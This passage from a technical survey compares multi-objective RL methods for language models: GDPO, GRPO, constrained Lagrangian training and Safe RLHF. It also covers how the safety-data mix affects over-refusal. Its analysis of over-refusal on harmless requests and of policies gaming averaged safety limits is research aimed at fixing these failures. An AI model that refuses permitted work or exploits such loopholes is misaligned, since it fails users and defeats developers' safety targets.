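In the mathematics experiment, models earned 1 point for a correct answer, the hard goal, and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, the easy one. Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and rose above GRPO's, which began to decline after about 400 steps.

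Training made responses much shorter, but on the AIME exam every model trained this way became less accurate than it had been before training:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Over-length: untrained | Over-length: GRPO | Over-length: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
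| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Accuracy instead rose on several easier benchmarks. GDPO improved on GRPO in every row of this table, but the length reward still lowered its accuracy on hard problems.

The obvious response is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried four values for this weight on the 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried a gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens.

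| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and the share of long answers was slightly lower at 0.5 than at 0.75. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

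Groups in which every answer is wrong probably account for much of it. All the correctness scores in such a group are 0, so length is the only term that varies. Under GRPO, the length weight then cancels, because it multiplies both the differences between totals and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this cancellation in groups of failed attempts by language model agents. Varying the coefficient on an extra reward over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. Under GDPO, a lower length weight still shrinks these groups' advantages relative to those of other groups, but it mainly slows the change, because nothing in the group offsets the reward for shorter answers.

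The gate removes this pressure, since a group of wrong answers earns no length reward. With GDPO and a length weight of 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but over-length answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate, lower weights consistently allowed more long answers, which is why Liu and colleagues describe the gated reward as more predictable. But under GDPO, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and AIME accuracy was no higher at 0.25 than at 1.

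GDPO's advantage is clearest at equal accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, gated GDPO with a weight of 1 reached 70.4% accuracy, with 4.9% of answers over the length limit. Gated GRPO needed a weight of 0.5 to reach the same accuracy, and 17.1% of its answers were over the limit. In a coding experiment with three rewards, GDPO's pass rates were within a percentage point of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, with fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

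### Results from other groups

Other researchers have had less success with GDPO. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen base models for accuracy and length. GDPO reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 33.3% to 14.7%, while 99.99% of its answers stayed within the length limit. Adding the raw rewards gave 46.3% accuracy, and normalising them separately without GDPO's batch-wise step gave 45.4%. This suggests that the batch-wise step, or the way they implemented it, caused the drop, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's finding that the step stabilises training. On tool calling, they found GDPO slightly more accurate than adding the raw rewards.

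DVAO multiplies GDPO's weights by each term's standard deviation, which cancels the separate normalisation and restores the original trade-off between the raw scores. DVAO therefore ranks rollouts within a group exactly as GRPO does, and only the overall size of the advantages differs. Its strong results in the paper that introduced it (47.5% accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 99.9% of answers within the limit) suggest that controlling the size of updates can matter as much as rebalancing the terms.

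*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in GDPO. A reward that is almost at its maximum may still vary slightly in many groups, and GDPO gives it full influence in each of them. The paper's method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the reward's average score as a share of its range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. In one experiment, the GDPO-trained model averaged 0.448 for correctness and 0.997 for length. At those averages, a $\gamma$ of 0.75 would give correctness about 50 times the weight of length.

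They compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a length reward that started to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma$ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The GRPO runs also included a format reward and a KL penalty, so the table does not isolate the effect of normalisation. GDPO and SA-MRPO are easier to compare with each other. SA-MRPO was more accurate but used more tokens, and its accuracy on AIME still fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

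*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four failed attempts with GDPO variants and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. One attempt ran out of memory and another was unstable, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself, but the advice is consistent with NVIDIA's results with gated rewards.

### When a term barely varies

The main objection to separate normalisation is that it can turn a trivial difference into a large one. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts have a safety score of 1 and the last scores either slightly or much lower. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3, is unrelated to safety within the group, and has the same weight as safety. The table shows how much the safety term contributes to the last rollout's advantage before GDPO's batch-wise step.

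| Safety score of the last rollout | Sum first | Normalise separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.03 | −3.87 |
| 0.90 | −0.31 | −3.87 |
| 0 | −2.43 | −3.87 |

Separate normalisation treats a slip of 0.01, which could easily be grader noise, the same as a complete violation. Summing the terms before normalising keeps the two far apart. GRPO has a similar problem when the totals barely differ, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by a small standard deviation makes updates noisier. With GDPO, the problem extends to every term, even when another term varies widely.

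*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) replies that the constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator stabilises a nearly constant reward. It does so only if it is large enough. The standard deviation in the first row is about 0.0024, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, a common default, has almost no effect. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would reduce the slip's contribution to −0.75 and leave the complete violation's at −3.72. The objection therefore holds for the usual settings, but a developer can largely fix the problem with a larger constant.

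Liu and colleagues did not include a safety reward in their experiments, so the effects described here for one that rarely varies are inferred. If nearly all of the grader's low scores are real violations, separate normalisation should help, because a single violation has a large effect however much helpfulness varies. If the grader gives slightly different scores to responses that are all safe, separate normalisation could cause over-refusal. Suppose two of four responses to a harmless question are refusals, each scoring 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.00 for safety, and the other two are good answers, each scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.98 for safety. GRPO favours the answers because their total scores are higher. Under GDPO with equal weights, the safety difference of 0.02 cancels the helpfulness difference of 0.8, so all four advantages are zero. Raising the safety weight even slightly would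 make training favour the refusals.

In the closest test of such noise, Wang and colleagues set the length reward to zero for a seemingly random share of responses, regardless of their length. With 10% of responses corrupted, GDPO lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With 30%, it lost 5.9 points, about half the gain from training, while SA-MRPO lost between 2 and 3 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the corruption was much larger than a change of 0.01.

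Experiments that do include safety rewards leave the question open. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train models that recommend films and games while respecting a user's sensitivities, such as a fear of firearms. The models rarely violated these sensitivities, but safety was the dense reward, and the researchers used separate normalisation to protect the sparser relevance reward from it.

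Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on helpfulness and safety together in *GD²PO* and report better results than with GRPO or GDPO. In its strictest form, their method discards any rollout that is above average on one reward and below average on another, because the opposing advantages partly cancel. That seems risky for dual-use requests. Among the four invented responses to the cleaning-product question, the full and borderline answers are above average on helpfulness but below average on safety, while the refusal and the safe partial answer are above average only on safety. The strict filter would discard all four, including the partial answer the developer wants. Their softer filter discards a rollout only when most of its signal cancels, so it could keep the partial answer.

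For a safety term, a pass-or-fail score is a simpler precaution. If the grader gives every acceptable response a score of exactly 1, the refusals and good answers in the harmless example tie on safety, and only helpfulness separates them. The score no longer distinguishes mild violations from severe ones, but GDPO would have erased that distinction anyway in a group with only one violation.

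## Setting limits and learning the weights during training

To set a fixed weight, a developer has to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth, and normalisation can then change the effective weight. It is often easier to specify the desired result, such as the most helpful model that complies with at most 5% of harmful requests. Constrained optimisation does this by maximising one goal subject to limits on the others, adjusting the weights during training to keep the policy within those limits.

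### The multiplier update

Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the policy's average helpfulness reward and $J_C(\theta)$ its average cost, here the share of harmful requests it complies with. If $d$ is the limit, the problem is:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

RL needs a single quantity to maximise, so the algorithm turns the limit into a penalty with a function called the Lagrangian:

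$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that never falls below zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It updates the policy with $\lambda$ held still, which is ordinary RL with a penalty of $\lambda$ on each harmful answer. Then it measures the cost and updates the multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

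$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose the multiplier is 1.0, the observed rate of harmful compliance is 8%, the limit is 5% and the step size is 10. The new multiplier is 1.0 + 10 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 1.3, so the penalty for each harmful answer rises by 30%. If the rate then fell to 4%, the multiplier would drop to 1.2, giving helpfulness more relative weight. The multiplier settles when the rate equals the limit, or at zero if the policy stays within the limit without a penalty.

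A policy that refuses everything meets a limit on harmful compliance, so over-refusal can have a limit of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \lambda_H\,(H - 0.05) - \lambda_O\,(O - 0.02)$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests the policy complies with, and $O$ is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Reflection had no over-refusal term when it trained Beam, and the model complied with fewer harmless requests as RL went on, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. With a limit on over-refusal, the weight $\lambda_O$ would have grown as needless refusals increased. Training can also limit length, as in LACONIC, which holds answers to an average token budget.

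Two limits can also be impossible to meet together. Both multipliers then keep rising, and helpfulness has less and less relative weight in the objective. A multiplier that never levels off is therefore a sign that a limit is too strict.

When $\lambda$ is fixed, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, so it misses the same parts of a frontier. The earlier example had a cautious model, a permissive model and a balanced one that scores 75% on both measures. If the limit on harmful compliance is 25%, the balanced model is the best choice that meets it. But the permissive model has the highest Lagrangian when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the cautious model does when $\lambda$ is above 1. The multiplier would repeatedly rise above 1 and fall back, and training would swing between the permissive and cautious models. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, use an augmented Lagrangian,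 whose penalty grows with the square of the violation. In this example, a strong enough squared penalty would give the balanced model the highest value.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made the first full use of this approach for language models in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. A few months earlier, *BeaverTails* (2023) had described a trial of PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a learned multiplier) on the same model.

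Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions raised agreement between workers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, $c$, with this loss for each pair:

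$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y^{+})-c(y^{-})\big) - \log\sigma\big(s^{+}c(y^{+})\big) - \log\sigma\big(s^{-}c(y^{-})\big)$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the more harmful response and $y^{-}$ the less harmful one. Each label $s$ is +1 if the workers marked that response harmful and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss, which depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so with this term alone, a limit on the average score would be meaningless. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

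Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost below zero, but they could not readily guarantee that with RL, so they limited the average cost instead. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and based each update on a moving average of the cost. They also divided the policy update by $1+\lambda$, so that a rising $\lambda$ would change the balance between the goals without making the policy updates larger.

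They ran three rounds, collecting new responses and training new graders each time. From the second round on, they also included prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness when humans judged, and by 245 and 268 when GPT-4 did.

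Three rounds of fresh data could have produced much of that improvement without a learned multiplier. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimum. Safe RLHF's lead therefore came either from changing the weight during training or from gaps between the weights tested, such as between 2 and 5. Even if a finer search would have found a fixed weight that did as well, the learned multiplier made that search unnecessary.

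The main results do not include an over-refusal rate. The gain in helpfulness makes blanket refusal unlikely, but it does not show whether the model refused harmless requests that look dangerous. Later, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) questioned the learned multiplier and proposed a fixed penalty instead.

### Learned multipliers in GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds learned multipliers to GRPO. Its costs are yes-or-no checks, so each limit is a rate, such as format errors in at most 1% of answers. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1.

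They found that the order of normalising and combining matters even more when the weights change. If the algorithm combines the scores first, it divides the total by a standard deviation that depends on every multiplier. Suppose 20% of a group's rollouts comply harmfully and 20% break the format, so each cost has a standard deviation of 0.4. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the three scores are unrelated. The table shows the size of each term's weight on its normalised score, ignoring the rule that the multipliers add up to 1.

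| Method | Multiplier on harm | Helpfulness | Harm | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalise | 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Combine, then normalise | 3 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Normalise, then combine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalise, then combine | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When the algorithm combines the scores before normalising them, tripling the multiplier on harm raises the weight on harm by only 50% and halves the weight on format, even if the model is still breaking the format limit. GDPO normalises each score before combining them, so tripling the multiplier changes only the weight on harm.

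Within this group, harm counts three times as much as format under either method. The problem arises across a batch, because this group's other terms shrink while groups without harmful answers keep their old denominators. The problem is worse in a group where only harmful compliance varies. If the algorithm combines the terms before normalizing them, the multiplier cancels there, as the length weight did in groups of wrong answers, so raising it adds no pressure against harmful compliance.

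Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first does not optimise the original Lagrangian exactly. But the multiplier update still uses the raw violation rate, so a term with too little influence gains weight until that rate falls. Yes-or-no costs also avoid the trivial score differences that normalising each term separately can magnify.

In a small simulation comparing the two methods, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal, with a limit of 1% each on stepping in lava and running its battery low. When the algorithm combined the scores first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When it normalised first, the rates rose towards their limits and training was more stable. In two variants with different limits, the agent trained by normalising first also performed better at the end. A chat model with the equivalent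 of the first result would comply with harmful requests far less often than its limit allowed, but would also refuse requests needlessly.

The language experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main reward and set limits on wrong answers, format errors and answers that were not whole numbers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

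| Training | 1.5B: correct | 1.5B: tokens | 3B: correct | 3B: tokens | 7B: correct | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 | 347 | 0.642 | 753 | 0.891 | 328 |
| GDPO | 0.629 | 297 | 0.770 | 330 | 0.768 | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.640 | 247 | 0.751 | 335 | 0.731 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.712 | 293 | 0.802 | 350 | 0.887 | 257 |

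At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's answers were half as long as those from Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation, so Constrained GRPO's 12-point lead in correctness may reflect a different balance between correctness and length more than a better algorithm. GDPO with a lower weight on length might have produced longer and more accurate answers. The comparison is fairer for the smallest model, where the two methods used nearly the same number of tokens. Constrained GRPO was still 8 points more accurate there.

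PPO-Lagrangian matched Constrained GRPO's correctness at the largest size but used 28% more tokens, and it did much worse at the smaller sizes. It also needs PPO's second network. Girgis and colleagues report one figure per setting and don't report the spread across repeated runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

The limits did not fully carry over to new problems. The required rate of correct answers was 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. The models met these targets on the training problems, but with separate normalisation they reached only 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues call the shift small, though the middle model missed its target by almost 10 points. A developer who needs 90% in use should measure the rate on held-out prompts and probably train towards a stricter limit.

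They also trained a driving model on a benchmark whose score is a product that drops to zero after any serious violation. Using this product as the RL reward lowered the model's score in real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612, while setting limits on violations instead raised it to 0.774.

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. With plain GRPO, the reasoning contradicted the final answer in 24.5% of cases. Adding a consistency score to the reward reduced the contradictions but lowered accuracy, and multiplying the reward by that score made both worse. Requiring a minimum average consistency, along with constraints on how well the reasoning matched the image, cut contradictions to 1.7% and raised accuracy above that of plain GRPO. These results count against multiplying by a pass-or-fail score. They are weaker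 evidence about OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies graded scores and so still separates a mild fault from a severe one.

### What an average can hide

An average failure rate can stay within its limit even if the policy fails on every request of one kind. If requests for help with stalking make up 4% of the harmful prompts, a policy could comply with all of them, refuse every other harmful request, and be under a 5% limit. The multiplier would then fall, weakening the training pressure against those failures.

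A limit's effect also depends on which prompts are included in the average. If a developer averages harmful compliance over all prompts and only one in ten is harmful, a 5% limit lets the policy comply with half of the harmful ones. Kancheti and colleagues addressed a related problem by measuring consistency only over correct answers. Otherwise, the policy could have met the limit by giving wrong answers backed by coherent reasoning.

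A separate limit for each category of harm would catch the stalking failures, but rates in small categories are noisy. If a model fails on 8 of 200 prompts, its measured rate is 4%, but its true rate could be about 7%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with a chosen probability.

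Another weakness of graded costs is that very safe responses can offset harmful ones. In Safe RLHF, one response with a cost of −10 cancels two with a cost of 5 each. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation and prevents it by counting every negative cost as zero. If the average cost is then limited to zero, a single harmful response exceeds the limit.

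Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the policy and of the pre-RL model from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists position by position. The developer can give the highest costs extra weight. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Safe RLHF gave safe responses to 93% of test prompts. The version of RAD that counts only the highest costs did so for 97%, but was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

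Both percentages come from the cost model used in training. When GPT-4o-mini judged responses to an outside set of harmful prompts, the version of RAD that focuses on the worst cases won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. The version that weights all costs equally lost slightly more often than it won. Focusing on the worst cases therefore seems to help slightly.

Hounie and colleagues go furthest by giving every training prompt its own multiplier. The probability of a stock refusal must stay above a minimum on each harmful prompt and below a maximum on each harmless one. After supervised fine-tuning with these limits, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused all the held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. When the limit applied to the average over prompts instead, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. In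 a separate search-ranking task, tightening the limit on the average barely changed the largest violations.

However, the helpfulness test used ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that look dangerous, which a model with a perfect refusal rate is most likely to get wrong. A floor on refusals also leaves no room for safe partial answers. If someone has mislabelled a harmless prompt as harmful, the floor pushes the model to refuse it. This is one reason Hounie and colleagues let training relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty.

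### Graders and thresholds

Training constrains the rate of harmful answers that the grader reports, and the true rate can be higher or lower. If a grader misses one in five harmful answers and makes no other mistakes, a reported rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%. If it instead catches every harmful answer but also flags 6% of safe partial answers, a policy that gives a safe partial answer to every harmful request will break a 5% limit without doing any harm. If the grader never flags refusals, the policy can easily get back under the limit by refusing more often, so the grader's false positives lead to refusals where a safe partial answer was possible.

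In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. The final rate of harmful responses, 2.45%, is more trustworthy than the cost model's scores because it comes from human labels. A developer who tracked only the cost model's average score could not have known whether the policy had become safer or had learned to produce harm that the cost model missed.

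Someone also has to choose the threshold. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards, in units that have no meaning outside their cost model. Rates like those in Constrained GRPO are easier to explain and defend, and people who set policy can debate whether 5% is acceptable without understanding reward scales. The choice still depends on what the model can achieve. Girgis and colleagues set lower correctness targets for their smaller models because an unreachable target can stall progress on the other limits. They offer no general method for choosing the level.

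A developer who expects the limit to change can postpone part of the decision until after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

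## Balancing through training data, preference pairs and model merging

Developers can also set the balance between goals without writing down any weight, through their choice of training examples. Suppose a developer runs SFT on $N_h$ refusals of harmful requests and $N_b$ answers to harmless ones. The average loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{N_h}{N_h+N_b}\,\bar{\ell}_h + \frac{N_b}{N_h+N_b}\,\bar{\ell}_b$$

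Here $\bar{\ell}_h$ and $\bar{\ell}_b$ are the average losses on the two kinds of example, so each kind's weight is its share of the data. If 500 of 5,000 examples are refusals, refusing has a weight of 0.10, and adding another 500 refusals raises it to 0.18. If the training software averages over tokens instead of examples, a one-line refusal counts for less than a long answer. In RL, the mix of prompts has a similar effect, which is why changing it shifted the balance with both rule-based rewards and TARS.

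### How much refusal data is too much

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe changing this weight by accident. They were training a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model and expanded its refusal data to 1,539 examples, but left the general instruction data at 200. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. They later varied the general share on purpose and kept the refusals and other examples fixed:

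| General data | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The test had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, and each row shows a single training run. The rise in over-refusal at 60% is two extra refusals, which could easily be chance. The fall from 11 refusals to 2 between the first and third rows is less likely to be chance.

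In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem on a larger scale. They used DPO to train two open models on about 260,000 general examples mixed with different amounts of safety data. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The hard prompts came from the researchers' own search app, and the WildChat prompts came from real chatbot conversations. The last column is the average score on the objective benchmarks, which include mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

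| Training | Safe on hard prompts | Safe on WildChat | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 70.9% | 90.3% | 67.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 77.6% | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Their method, 14,000 safety examples | 90.2% | 93.5% | 67.9% |

Tripling the safety data made the model safer but lowered its benchmark performance by 7.5 points. A Qwen model lost 8.3 points. Tan and colleagues describe the result as an "over-safe" model, but the benchmarks measure ability, and they report no separate over-refusal rate for this experiment. The results show that a lot of safety data can reduce a model's general ability, which is a different problem from refusing harmless requests.

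Their remedy was to choose the safety data by type. Some prompts contain dangerous facts without malicious intent, some express malicious intent without explicit dangerous content, and some do both. Safety on the intent prompts levelled off after about 3,000 examples, but safety on the factual prompts kept rising because the model needs knowledge to handle them. For example, it has to know that acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller, while the similar-sounding acetomorphine is heroin. The final mix had 10,000 factual examples, 3,000 intent examples and 1,000 that combined the two.

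The 14,000-example run also used a modified form of DPO that trains mainly on the most important parts of each response, so the comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of the data. Its large lead appears only on the researchers' private test; on WildChat, plain DPO with 60,000 examples was slightly safer.

Other work gives little support for a universal ratio of safety examples to examples against over-refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) settled on 1,200 of each. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that two or three harmful prompts for every harmless prompt that looks harmful worked best in its contrastive training stage. In *DataRx* (2026), safer models generally refused more harmless requests, but adding more safety data from the BeaverTails dataset made models less safe. The paper attributes this to noisy examples,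 so the content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, suggest why training on refusal data also makes models refuse harmless requests. One of their harmful prompts asks for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model also learns to associate "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such harmless wording a refusal trigger.

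To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. They kept only the rewritten prompts that GPT-4o answered. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed initially refused 3.6% of these prompts. After SFT on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary instructions, it still refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless questions the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

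The remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched harmless examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives results for the same Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: general questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
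| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful compliance (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented much of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. Every refusal rate in this experiment stayed above the original model's, although Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals below that level. The baseline was also unusually bad, refusing 96% of school mathematics problems, which makes the method look better by comparison. Menezes and colleagues reduced over-refusal to below 10% with a training mix that was about half general instructions.

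The explanation itself has better support. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser paraphrases, refusals on general questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and to 60.3% with the loosest. The pattern also held when they trained with rule-based RL instead of SFT. However, they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a safe partial answer to a harmful request would count as harmful compliance.

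*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone, then on the same prompts with an equal number of harmless ones written to look like attacks. With the hardest harmful prompts, adding the harmless ones raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 5.1%. Refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from about a third to about 15%.

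### Training on the reason without the refusal

The triggers come from the prompts, but the wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety dataset into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the responses to the harmful prompts. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts and MaliciousInstruct's harmful prompts that two of the models answered.

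| Response to harmful prompts in training | Llama: harmless | Llama: harmful | Mistral: harmless | Mistral: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Training on rationales alone, without the refusal statement, greatly reduced over-refusal and slightly increased harmful compliance. The Llama model trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on rationales gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the rationale-only model replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous. The two Llama models complied about equally often on four sets of harmful prompts designed to get past a model's defences.

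Kim and Kim suspected that the repeated opening was teaching the models to react to surface features. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the Llama model's rate of answering harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The rate was 55% with 15 different refusal statements, compared with 39% with just one. In another test, they added the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The effect extended somewhat beyond the chosen word, since the model's rate of answering harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose.

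The form of the refusals also affected how much over-refusal increased as safety data was added. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the Llama model answered fell from 48% to 16% with training on statements alone, but only from 71% to 70% with rationales alone. A developer who needs more safety data can therefore avoid much of the usual increase in over-refusal by using rationales instead of statements.

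However, these models had very little training, and Meta's own chat version of the same Llama model answered 85% of the harmless prompts. Kim and Kim have not shown that removing refusal statements would improve a model that has had full post-training. Their judge was also strict, counting any disclaimer on a harmless prompt as a refusal. A product may also need to tell users clearly that it will not help, and a response that only explains the dangers does not do that.

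### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

SFT gives the model one response to imitate. DPO uses a better response $y^{+}$ and a worse one $y^{-}$ to the same prompt, and minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}$$

This is the loss for training a preference grader, but the grader's score is replaced by how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The margin $m$ grows as the policy shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. The constant $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty. DPO needs no grader and no rollouts during training, so it takes much less compute than RL.

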